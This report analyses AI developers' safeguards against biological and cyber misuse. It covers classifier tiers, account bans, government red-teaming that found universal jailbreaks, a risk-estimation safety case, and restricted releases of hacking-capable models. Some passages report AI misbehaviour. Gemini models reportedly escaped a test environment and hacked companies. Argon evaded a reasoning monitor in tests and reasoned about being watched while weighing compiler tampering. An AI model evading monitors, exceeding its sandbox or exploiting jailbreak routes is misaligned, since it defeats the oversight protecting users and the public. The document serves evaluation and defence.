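Outside the model, OpenAI added two automated checks on all of the agent's traffic, which covers the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer. The first check is a fast classifier that decides only whether the content concerns biology. If it does, the content goes to a reasoning model, a language model that works through intermediate steps before answering. This second check decides which category of the policy the content belongs to, and so whether the user may see it.

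The first tier reduces computation, as the first stage of Anthropic's rebuilt classifiers later did. OpenAI's first tier checks only the topic, which is easier to recognise than intent, whereas Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of harm.

OpenAI published these results at launch:

| Tier | Task | Test material | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Separate biology from other subjects | Examples resembling live traffic, with machine-made labels | 96.0% | 73.7% |
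| Reasoning monitor | Separate weaponisation and high-risk dual-use content from other biology | Deliberately hard examples, labelled by biologists | 83.8% | 64.7% |

OpenAI published the monitor's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, instead of its false-positive rate. Calculating that rate from precision requires knowing what share of the test examples were harmful. If half were harmful, a precision of 64.7% would mean that the monitor wrongly flagged about 46% of the harmless ones. If a tenth were harmful, the rate would be about 5%. OpenAI said it had favoured recall and accepted that the system would sometimes block safe uses.

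If the topic classifier misses harmful content, the second check never runs, so a miss is worse than a wrong flag. Multiplying the two recall figures suggests that the two tiers together would catch about 80% of harmful content, but the figures come from different tests. The second test was meant to be hard and included jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version of the monitor, so the system probably catches more than 80% of ordinary harmful requests.

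The model's own training stops some of these attempts before the other layers do. Without those layers, it answered safely on 87.9% of prompts from red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini, an earlier model that OpenAI had not rated High. It answered safely on 96.9% of a filtered set of borderline and high-risk prompts resembling real use.

### Reviews and bans

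OpenAI also scans conversations to find people trying to build a biological threat. Automated systems flag suspicious accounts, and human reviewers, including specialists in biological threats, decide whether to ban them. OpenAI tries to recognise banned users who return under another account, and in extreme cases it may inform the police.

OpenAI's argument relies heavily on bans. The company accepted that a dangerous answer might get past every filter, but claimed that it would then find the user and respond before the misuse led to severe harm. Whether that is true depends on how long it takes to ban a user.

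The published test of this claim was small. OpenAI ran two days of red-teaming traffic through its enforcement system, which queued every active red-teamer for high-risk human review, and staff banned them all. People who attack a product all day produce many warning signs, so the exercise does not show whether the system would notice someone who asks one careful question a week. OpenAI gave no figures for how long a ban took or how easily a banned user could open a new account.

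OpenAI set up a team to reproduce and fix jailbreaks that surface after release. OpenAI looks for them on social media, in live traffic and through a bug bounty, in which selected researchers try to use a single strategy to get the model to answer a series of biological questions.

### Tests by contractors and novices

Sixteen experienced red-teamers with relevant doctorates tried to get dangerous biological help from a pre-release version of ChatGPT agent. They submitted 110 exchanges they considered unsafe and flagged 69 others for review, including 25 because the model had refused something harmless. Sixteen of the 179 exchanges exceeded OpenAI's internal risk limits. OpenAI either fixed each one or decided on review that its policy allowed the content, which left the product unchanged. It did not say how many fell into each group.

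The research group FAR.AI tested ChatGPT agent for 40 hours over two weeks and found three weaknesses, each of which could be used to bypass some layers of the safeguards but not all. It judged the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested similarly. It also warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could make that monitoring a single point of failure.

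OpenAI then tested how much ChatGPT agent, with its safeguards in place, helps people without a background in the field. Participants took two one-hour quizzes about producing dangerous biological agents, one with search engines alone and one with ChatGPT agent as well. On the quiz about abrin, a plant toxin, the average score was 44.7% without ChatGPT agent and 50.5% with it. On the anthrax quiz, the average was 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it.

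OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, which it set at 0.6 standard deviations, and found none, so a smaller benefit is still possible. OpenAI also cited the study as evidence that people could not gather dangerous knowledge bit by bit over many sessions. The study is weak evidence for that claim because it used a one-hour quiz, while the attack OpenAI itself described involves weeks or months of questioning.

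The system card describes measures against theft of the model's weights only in general terms. The commentary *ChatGPT Agent* criticized OpenAI for not saying whether it had implemented the security controls its framework requires at the High level, and added that the standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim that it had.

### What the government testers could see

Two government bodies also tested ChatGPT agent under voluntary agreements. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked the protections against biological misuse. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had early access to prototypes and also looked for ordinary security flaws in the agent.

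OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that from May 2025 UK AISI had access to unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse. AISI could also read the monitor's reasoning about an exchange, which shows a tester why an attempt failed. OpenAI switched off some protections during the tests, including account bans, so that AISI could probe the others separately. The two teams met about once a week.

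Criminals have none of these advantages, so an attack that the testers find in a few hours would probably take an outsider longer. If the testers find nothing despite so much help, that is better evidence that the safeguards are strong than the same result from outsiders.

UK AISI describes universal jailbreaks as techniques that override safeguards across a range of harmful request categories. Its tests of ChatGPT agent covered a narrower range, because AISI used a set of biological queries that OpenAI supplied. In its account of the tests, OpenAI does not say how many queries an attack had to unlock to count as universal, or how complete the answers had to be. The results are therefore hard to compare with the counts from Anthropic's bounties, which had a published scoring rule.

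Over four rounds of attack and repair, AISI found seven universal attacks. It developed them against o3 and an earlier version of the safeguards, and the attacks also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven. At launch, OpenAI said it would give AISI the updated system for further testing, so it released the agent without waiting for AISI to check the final version.

The work continued through the release of GPT-5 in August, and by September AISI had sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded by changing the product, its policy enforcement and the training of its classifiers. Some of the flaws were in the product's configuration, which let harmful content enter or leave without triggering any check. The gap in Anthropic's coverage of its contractor platforms was a similar failure. Recall figures would not reflect either problem, because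 they cover only content that reaches the classifier.

According to OpenAI, AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Near the end of testing, finding a universal attack on the whole system took sophisticated techniques and triggered many flags, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready. This wording implies that AISI could still find such attacks. OpenAI did not say how many attacks worked on the last version AISI tested.

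CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT agent. Under certain conditions, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI at first thought the flaws couldn't be exploited, but then built a demonstration that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The finding concerns the safety of the agent's users rather than help with weapons, but it shows how a weakness that looks harmless alone can become serious when combined with another.

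### Who published what

Most of the detail about this work comes from the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic each described their collaborations in posts in September 2025, and the institutes published short statements that refer readers to those posts. NIST said CAISI's research with UK AISI led to concrete security improvements at both companies. UK AISI said the work was meant to inform governments about AI risks and help developers make their systems more secure.

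The parallel work with Anthropic included attacks on its Constitutional Classifiers. In its summary of the collaborations, the law firm Burges Salmon said that access before release, live signals from the classifiers and sustained contact led to more sophisticated findings and faster fixes.

A drawback of this arrangement is that dependence on voluntary access gives an institute reason to let the company announce the institute's findings. The figure of seven attacks comes from OpenAI. Keeping working attacks secret is sensible, but the same reason does not apply to the number of attacks that still worked at the end.

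### AISI's method for judging safeguards

In February 2025, three months before it began testing OpenAI's safeguards, UK AISI published *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a method for deciding whether such safeguards are good enough. Under this method, a developer first states the requirement, which covers what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must withstand and what the developer is assuming. For example, a rule that users may not carry out cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards must prevent users from using the model to do so.

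The developer next describes the safeguards. Some stop people with access from getting harmful help, some keep dangerous people from gaining access, and others maintain these protections over time. The developer then gathers evidence, using methods such as red-teaming and fixed sets of prompts, and has outsiders produce or check some of it. Because new jailbreaks keep appearing, the developer must also plan to repeat the assessment after release. Finally, it explains why the evidence and the plan together meet the requirement. AISI recommends showing that explanation to outside reviewers and suggests publishing it, with redactions if needed.

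OpenAI's system card covers most of these topics but gives the least support for the last step of its argument. In a few paragraphs, OpenAI argues that universal jailbreaks are hard to find, that it may ban people who look for them, and that it expects to discover and fix those that become public. It doesn't estimate the risk associated with any of these points, and it kept its fuller safeguards report internal.

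*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could supply such an estimate. It describes an invented company that measures how long red-teamers need to get harmful answers and converts that time into expected harm. AISI, Redwood Research, the research programme MATS and MIT collaborated on the paper.

### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

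The calculation assumes that safeguards work by wasting an attacker's time. People who want to cause harm differ in how long they will persist, and the longer the work takes, the more of them give up. The expected harm per year is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a success, p(t) is the chance that someone who spends time t will succeed, and f(t) describes how attackers differ in the time they are willing to spend. The developer calculates this once for a world without the model and once for a world with the guarded model. The difference is the risk that the model adds.

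Red-teaming enters through p(t). Let Q be the number of harmful requests that a person gets through per day with an unguarded model, so that r requests take r/Q days. If evading the safeguards for those r requests takes a further E(r) days, then

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

In words, an attacker has the same chance of success after the same number of answers but reaches that point later.

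Some invented figures show the effect. Suppose ten people a year try to cause harm by a certain route, each needs 200 answers, and anyone who finishes the work has a 5% chance of success. An unguarded model gives each person ten answers a day, so the work takes 20 days. If 60% would persist that long, the expected number of successes is 10 × 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.3 a year. If safeguards add 60 days and only 10% would persist for the full 80, the number falls to 0.05. If the work takes 100 days without AI and 6% would persist that long, 0.03 successes a year would be expected anyway. The guarded model therefore adds 0.02 expected successes a year, compared with 0.27 for the unguarded model.

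Account bans would make red-teaming slow and erratic, so Clymer and colleagues measure their effect separately. In the main test, the company tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their time instead. A second team estimates the size of this penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks, and experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods that the team cannot use.

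The company continues testing after release and commits to bringing the risk back down within a month if the estimated risk approaches its limit. To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak suddenly appearing. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the limit because attackers still needed time to do the work.

### Where the argument is weakest

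Safeguards no longer slow an attacker down at every step once the attacker has a universal jailbreak, because each answer after the first takes almost no extra time. If a red-teamer finds one in seven hours, the work in the invented example takes about 21 days instead of 80, and nearly all of the deterrent effect disappears. The argument then depends on how quickly the company bans the attacker or blocks the jailbreak. There is little public evidence on either point for ChatGPT agent. AISI tested with bans switched off, and OpenAI's trial of its enforcement lasted two days.

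The formula also treats attempts as independent, but one person can publish a jailbreak and help every other attacker at once. The simulation accounts for this only if the company learns of the jailbreak, so Clymer and colleagues have their red team search social media and black markets. If an attacker keeps a jailbreak private, the one-month clock does not start.

Clymer and colleagues also assume that the model adds serious risk only by helping novices, whom they define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. OpenAI's own threat model also includes experts, who may need only a few answers to get unstuck. Clymer and colleagues concede that their kind of argument is hard to make where a few requests can cause great harm, and they leave harms that unfold too quickly for a response as an open problem.

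Experts must judge several inputs that red-teaming does not provide: how many people will try each year, how long they will persist and how much damage a success would do. If the experts double their estimate of yearly attempts, the estimated risk doubles, however well the safeguards were measured. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. A company can choose pessimistic values, but they warn that too much pessimism produces false alarms that burden developers.

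The case also depends on the model behaving in tests as it does in use. This is supported partly by the claim that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. That judgement was about the models of early 2025, and a developer would have to make it again for each new model.

Writing down such a calculation is still useful, because the company has to state which numbers it is guessing, and a critic can change one of them and see whether the conclusion still holds. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the safety case as one possible approach. A developer might instead show that its model lacks the dangerous ability, or reduce the damage by strengthening the likely targets.

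### The time needed to find a universal jailbreak

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, reports a 40-fold difference in the effort its experts needed to break two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. According to the British government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours. AISI still found one in every system it tested, and the strength of the safeguards varied between models.

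Making jailbreaks slower to find matters most when the developer keeps fixing them. If an attacker needs access for 60 days and the developer fixes each jailbreak within a day, the attacker has to find about 60 of them. At ten minutes each, that takes ten hours. At 40 times that effort, it takes 400 hours, and every failed attempt gives the developer another chance to notice and ban the account. If the developer never finds the jailbreak, the attacker needs only one, and the extra effort adds less than seven hours.

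The 40-fold figure also compares just two models, on the requests where the safeguards are strongest, so it does not mean that AI systems in general became 40 times harder to break. A developer that protects biology well may still protect other subjects poorly. Comparing companies is even harder. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published by GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective or how they compare across models.

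The December report covers models released up to October 2025. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can find jailbreaks, the report's figures for expert hours understate what an attacker can achieve, and testers also need to count the computing power used and the number of flags the attack sets off.

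The models behind the safeguards have also become more capable, so a successful jailbreak is more useful to an attacker. In AISI's hardest category of cybersecurity tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 52.4% of the time and its successor GPT-5.5 71.4%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. GPT-5.5 would therefore pose the greater risk even if both models took the same number of hours to jailbreak.

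## Claude Mythos Preview and Gemini 4 Argon: release to vetted organisations first

Ordinary customers could use Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, with safeguards meant to block dangerous answers. For models with strong hacking skills, developers have also used a simpler measure and released them only to organisations they have vetted. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. Google did the same with Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September, then opened it to paying customers two weeks later.

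Blocking answers is harder in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things. A bank's security team and a criminal may both ask a model to find a flaw in a payment program and build a working attack on it. The team needs the attack to prove that the flaw is real and to check that the repair works. A classifier given only the request has little basis for telling the two apart, so restricted release relies on checking who is asking.

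Staged release predates these two models. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in increasingly large versions, according to its own account quoted in *staged release*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. In May it also published samples of the models' writing so that people could train detectors for machine-written text before the largest version came out. Anyone could use each version of GPT-2 once it was released. Anthropic and Google limited who could use their models, but they also wanted to give others time to prepare.

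### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found, and in some cases exploited, zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) in major software infrastructure. Some of the bugs were decades old and had escaped extensive review, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group. Within days of the launch, senior federal financial officials held a special meeting with the heads of major US banks to discuss the model.

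After finding a flaw, an intruder usually still has to get into a network, move from one computer to another and gain wider permissions before reaching anything valuable, and a mistake along the way can end the attempt. UK AISI tested whether Mythos Preview could do all of this in a simulated 32-step network attack. It finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version of the model later finished it in 6 of 10.

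Small gains in reliability at each step compound over a 32-step attack. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need a success rate of about 96.3% at each step to finish 30% of its attempts (0.963^32 ≈ 0.3), and about 98.4% to finish 60%. Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often retry one, so these percentages only illustrate how a modest improvement at each step can double the number of completed attacks.

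Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement well. If the two versions were equally capable, chance alone would give the newer one a lead this large nearly one time in five. The tests are stronger evidence that the model can complete such an attack, since a single success establishes that. At a 30% success rate, an attacker who could make five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, though, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, and a simulation without defenders doesn't capture that risk.

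### Project Glasswing

Instead of releasing Mythos Preview to the public, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, a joint effort with dozens of partners from the software industry. Working with software makers helps when flaws are in widely used programs, because a company that fixes its own product can send the fix to every customer, including those who will never have access to the model.

Only organisations in Project Glasswing could use Mythos Preview, whereas vetting for Opus 4 just exempted some customers from the classifiers. Public access came only with a successor, which Anthropic released as Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, each with a different level of safeguards.

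### Google's Fairwind Program

Google restricted access to smaller cybersecurity models before it had Argon. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced that only governments and trusted partners would get Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model specialised in finding and repairing flaws. On 2 September, Google launched the Fairwind Program, which at first offered a successor to that model along with CodeMender, a tool that runs the new model on an organisation's code and checks the repairs. More than 650 partners were taking part, according to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* by Four Flynn (2026), a Google vice president responsible for security and privacy.

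Google gives priority to governments and national cyber authorities, to operators of essential services such as hospitals, energy and telecommunications, and to companies whose software many others depend on. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* names Accenture, CrowdStrike, Snowflake and Wiz among the partners. Google owns Wiz, a cloud security business, so it has given early access to at least one of its own companies.

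Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets out the conditions for access. Google checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. An approved organisation may give access only to its internal cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams. It must track how employees use the model, and it may not share or resell access. Employees sign in individually with phishing-resistant authentication, which is designed to stop fake login pages from capturing usable credentials.

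The conditions also limit partners to authorised attack simulations, malicious software analysis and reverse engineering (taking a program apart to work out how it functions), all for defence or academic research. Google does not explain on that page how it would detect a partner that used a permitted task as cover for an attack. A request to test a network looks the same whether or not the network's owner has agreed, so Google must either trust the partner or ask for proof of permission.

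Google gave Argon to Fairwind partners first when it announced the model on 30 September. Inc. Russia reported that Google switched off the model's cybersecurity restrictions for these partners and its own teams. Google also takes part in a voluntary US process that gives government agencies access to models before release.

### How access to Argon widened

Google at first gave no date for a public release. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reported only that paying users of the programming interface and subscribers to Google AI Ultra, an expensive consumer plan, would get access next. Soon afterwards, on 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model was available "for everyone", which in practice meant developers and paying subscribers. Google widened access to Fairwind at the same time, according to Punto Informatico's *Gemini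 4 Argon*.

Unlike the version given to the first partners, the public version refuses requests such as writing exploit code, which takes advantage of a flaw. Google had ended the restriction on the model as a whole but still withheld its most dangerous uses. After 13 October, protection against criminals depended much more on refusals and classifiers, which people can try to get around, and less on vetting customers.

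Google did the same with Argon's successor, Gemini 4 Carbon. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026) reported at the end of October that some cyber defenders would get Carbon first. Google opened it to other customers two weeks later, as the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noted.

Google tested Carbon's hacking skills without guardrails. Carbon scored 54.8% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can tell which flaws an attacker could exploit, compared with 42.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the figures Hindustan Times published. Carbon's result helps in deciding whether to limit access, but it does not show how much help a member of the public could get from the model despite its safeguards.

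### The safeguards on the public version

Google used the two weeks to strengthen Argon's protections before the wider release. Inc. Russia lists four areas of work: countering misuse, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; countering hidden instructions in outside material; monitoring the model's reasoning; and isolating test environments. Dragan and Popa (2026) presented Google's approach in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* on the day access widened.

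Google trained Argon to refuse dangerous requests and says that it blocks more prompts about weapons than earlier Gemini models did. Punto Informatico describes three further layers of protection that work in real time. The first examines the request together with the rest of the conversation. The second uses internal components to look for harmful inputs that appear innocent. The third follows the model's reasoning and stops a conversation that becomes dangerous. These layers resemble Anthropic's rebuilt classifiers, which also combined the conversation's text with signals from inside the model.

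Google added a separate misalignment monitor that reads an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. If Argon begins to go beyond what the user intended, the monitoring system can stop the task, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained*. Google also trained the model to respect the limits of the system it works in, to report failures honestly and to ask a person for confirmation.

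Google had a recent reason to take this danger seriously. In September, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Gemini models had escaped their test environment and hacked three companies, according to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*.

### What the tests of Argon found

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes trusted access as one of five kinds of protection. The others are training, real-time safeguards, monitoring and account enforcement after launch, and "AI control", meaning measures to catch or prevent harmful actions by the model itself. The report is 217 pages long, and a separate model card is 14. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the length but found many scores impossible to interpret.

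According to the model card, Argon's red-teaming results "satisfied required launch thresholds". To judge this, readers would need to know what the thresholds were, how long the red-teamers worked and how serious the successful attacks were. Anthropic published more of this detail about its bounties. The commentary also accuses Google of switching between two older models in its comparisons so that Argon always came out ahead.

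Google published a clearer number for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or piece of code that the model will read. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, 0.7% of such attacks succeeded against Argon, and none succeeded against Carbon. Even thezvi called Argon's resistance world class. A 0.7% rate can still matter for an agent that reads a lot of hostile material. If 100 attempts each had an independent 0.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed about half the time.

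The monitoring results are less reassuring. Argon's chain of thought is readable by default, but the model could often evade a monitor in tests that gave it a reason to. It did worse on hard tasks when it did so, which limits how much harm it could do unnoticed. The monitor is therefore most useful for dangerous tasks that are too hard for the model to complete without reasoning openly. For easier tasks, Google needs other checks, such as limits on what the agent can access.

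Argon also showed much more evaluation awareness than earlier Gemini models. In one test it considered tampering with a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. It decided against this, and its reasoning mentioned that it could become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. Its decision is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave outside a test. According to thezvi, the evidence is mixed on how much this awareness affected the results.

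Google reported that, with Carbon, alerts about serious behaviour conflicting with instructions fell by almost 80% during coding work with its own teams. The model may behave better or the monitor may catch less, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of planted examples of bad behaviour the monitor catches.

### What a list of approved users can and cannot stop

Restricted access works best against people with no connection to an approved organisation. A criminal who could otherwise have bought an ordinary subscription must first get into an approved organisation or deceive the developer during vetting. The developer can also identify the organisation responsible for each request and, with fewer customers, examine unusual activity more closely.

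Attackers who want to use the model can target the approved organisations. Phishing-resistant authentication prevents one common kind of credential theft, but someone who takes over an employee's computer after the employee has signed in may still be able to use the model. The risk grows with the number of partners. If each partner had a 0.1% chance per month of losing control of an account (an invented figure), and the losses were independent, the chance of at least one loss in a month would be about 5% with 50 partners and 48% with 650. A programme therefore cannot add partners indefinitely and keep the same level of protection.

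Insiders are harder to stop, since they have a legitimate account and a plausible reason for dangerous requests. Google checks the backgrounds of partner organisations but leaves them to track their own employees. Usage records may help investigators identify someone afterwards, but they prevent misuse only if somebody reviews them in time. The insider risk extends to Google's own employees, because internal teams also have the version without cybersecurity restrictions.

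Prompt injection can let people without an account misuse these models. Defenders use the models to examine suspicious code and files, which attackers may have written. Hidden instructions in that material could redirect an agent that runs the unrestricted model and has access to the defender's systems. Google's low rate of successful injections therefore matters more for Fairwind partners than for someone asking the public version to summarise an article.

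Vetting customers does not protect the weights, and the security Google recommends at its cyber threshold is not meant to stop well-resourced states. A state that cannot get approval for Fairwind could try to steal the model instead. Restricted release may make the weights more attractive to steal, because a thief cannot buy the same ability.

A developer also cannot control what others release. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has since matched Mythos in UK AISI's cyber tests. If a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, attackers can use that one. The problem becomes permanent once the ability appears in an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Flynn writes that smaller open-weight models may still struggle with complex repairs. This suggests a gap that defenders can use, though he does not estimate how long it will last.

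### Time for defenders, and the objections

Flynn's main argument for Fairwind is that early access gives defenders an "adaptation window" to strengthen their systems before criminals can use the new abilities. Once defenders repair a flaw, attackers cannot exploit it, however good their model is. This makes time more valuable in cybersecurity than in biology, where people cannot patch weaknesses in the human body.

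There is some evidence that the models help. According to Inc. Russia, Argon found a critical vulnerability that earlier models had missed in medical software used by hospitals around the world, and the flaw exposed patients' personal data. Flynn says organisations using CodeMender can produce tested repairs in minutes instead of weeks.

Once a repair is written, the software's maker still has to test and distribute it, and each user has to install it. If a maker needs ten days and a hospital needs another month, a two-week head start covers the maker's work but leaves the hospital exposed for most of that month. Publishing a repair can also help attackers, who may compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. A short head start helps most with software that updates automatically and least with equipment that somebody has to take out of service to update.

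ARI accepts that the danger is real but objects to developers managing it themselves. It argues that Mythos shows the need to replace "voluntary, developer-controlled oversight" with independent assurance before deployment. Under Project Glasswing and Fairwind, the developer decides whether its model is dangerous, who is trustworthy and when the restriction ends. The developer also gains customers from the programme and may lose sales by extending the restriction. An outside body could check the reasons for a restriction and object if a developer lifted it too early.

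Restricted access also favours organisations that already have money and connections. Organisations apply to Fairwind through Google Cloud, and Google directs non-customers to sign up. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may need the help more than a large company with its own security department. Flynn's partial answer is that any Google Cloud customer can use CodeMender with publicly available models, and that repairs to common software protect everyone who depends on it. This spreads some of the benefit, but the partners still choose which software to examine first.

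A developer could address these objections without releasing a dangerous model to everyone immediately. It could let outsiders examine the decision to restrict access, reserve places for small software projects and publish how many flaws partners found and repaired. OpenAI's Daybreak programme for GPT-6 Astra raises the same question of who should qualify for looser restrictions.

### The evidence behind the two decisions

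Anthropic had stronger evidence that its model could do something new. Once a software maker has repaired a bug that Mythos Preview found, other people can examine the bug and judge how hard it was to find. UK AISI, an outside tester, also used a simulation to measure the model's ability to complete an attack. Both results are directly relevant to Anthropic's reason for withholding the model, but they don't show how long Anthropic should restrict it or whether its partners would use the time well.

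Google's case for restricting Argon depended less on the model having a unique ability. Engadget reported that Argon tied for first place with GPT-6 Astra and xAI's Grok 4.7 on CWE-bench, a test of repairing flaws. The tie weakens any claim that Argon gave defenders something attackers could not find elsewhere, though models that repair flaws equally well may not be equally good at attacking. Inc. Russia noted at the announcement that nobody had independently verified Google's benchmark results.

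Google's later safety report covers independent outside testing, evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in tests. In it, Google acknowledges that it cannot rule out that Argon has reached several capability thresholds. The report gives outsiders a good deal to examine, but it is dated October, after Fairwind partners first received Argon on 30 September. Even less was public about Carbon during its restricted period. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, in a version that includes an update from 5 November, lists no card for Carbon, although Google had begun giving the model to defenders about a week earlier.

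## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model with two levels of safeguards

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a single model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5, which blocks most advanced work in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights, but Anthropic lifts some of the blocks for organisations it has vetted. The release combined the classifiers of Opus 4 with the restricted access of Mythos Preview, so the public could use the model for ordinary work while only a small group could use its hacking capabilities.

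At first, only the partners in Project Glasswing received Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said selected life scientists would later get a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones still in place. Each vetted customer would therefore get only the dangerous abilities its work requires.

### What happens when a classifier fires

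Fable 5 kept the classifiers against chemical and biological weapons that Anthropic had used since Opus 4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes new classifiers for four subjects:

- In cybersecurity, they cover writing exploits and other parts of an attack, such as moving through a network, including work that defenders also do.
- In biology and chemistry, they cover most requests.
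- They cover distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs.
- In frontier AI development, they cover narrow subjects such as the design of AI chips and the systems for training very large models.

The cybersecurity safeguard has two stages, a probe followed by a language model, like Anthropic's rebuilt classifiers. Anthropic weighted the training examples towards long tasks in which the model uses tools, because such tasks make widespread abuse possible.

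When one of the new classifiers fires in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the app tells the user. By default, developers who use the API get a block and a reason, but they can choose to have Opus answer.

With this fallback, a false alarm disrupts the user less than a refusal would, since the user still gets an answer from a capable model. Anthropic could therefore set the classifiers to catch many requests that it knew were probably harmless. An attacker whom Fable 5 blocks can also still get whatever help Opus 4.8 would give, though for some tasks that is far less. In a test of building attacks on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a complete working exploit in 88.4% of 250 trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%.

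According to Anthropic's original description, quoted in Willison (2026), the safeguard on AI development would at first make Fable 5 give less effective help without telling the user or switching models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. With this design, a researcher who gets a poor result cannot tell whether the model or the safeguard caused it. Two days after the launch, Anthropic changed the safeguard to a fallback like the others.

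Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to find attacks spread over many requests. It said it would not train models on the data and would log every time an employee looked at it.

### Significant help without crossing CB-2

Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It also concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Both can be true because the test for CB-2 is whether a model can replace the rare experts a team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a novel weapon. A model could help a state programme that already employs such experts work faster and be more likely to succeed, without replacing any of them.

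Anthropic called the judgement much less clear than for earlier models and thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. Its strongest evidence for this came from a harmless exercise in protecting crops from an engineered disease. Six biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence. Three were experts in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the teams with a general microbiologist beat all three expert teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

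With six teams, the result is only suggestive. If expertise made no difference and every ranking were equally likely, general teams would take the top two places one time in five (3/6 × 2/5). Every team had the model, so the graders estimated the 72.5 days rather than measuring people working without it.

Other results counted against CB-2. In a separate trial, five teams of three used the model to plan catastrophic biological scenarios, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. The model rarely had ideas that experts considered new, and it sometimes carried out plans after noticing flaws in them. Anthropic could not test the biological designs in a laboratory, so it does not know whether they would have worked.

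Anthropic added the broad biology classifiers even though it had decided that the model was below CB-2, so that decision mattered less for the public version. The model could still be stolen, however, because Anthropic kept its ASL-3 security, which does not cover state programmes that target the company. Anthropic acknowledged that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting the model's biological abilities without safeguards. It is therefore least able to keep out the groups that Mythos 5 could help most. Anthropic said it saw no sign that such states were making this a priority, and rated the overall risk from novel weapons as low but higher than for any earlier model.

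### Tests of the cybersecurity safeguards

Anthropic wrote a set of offensive tasks, such as exploiting a flaw or creating ransomware, that its earlier models could usually complete. So if an attacker could not get Fable 5 to complete one, it was probably because of the safeguards rather than a lack of ability. Most testers worked from these tasks. Some attacked Fable 5, and others attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards.

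| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated red-teamer | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task, with the chance to go back after a block | Completed 5% of simple tasks, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that worked on one simpler task each |
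| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
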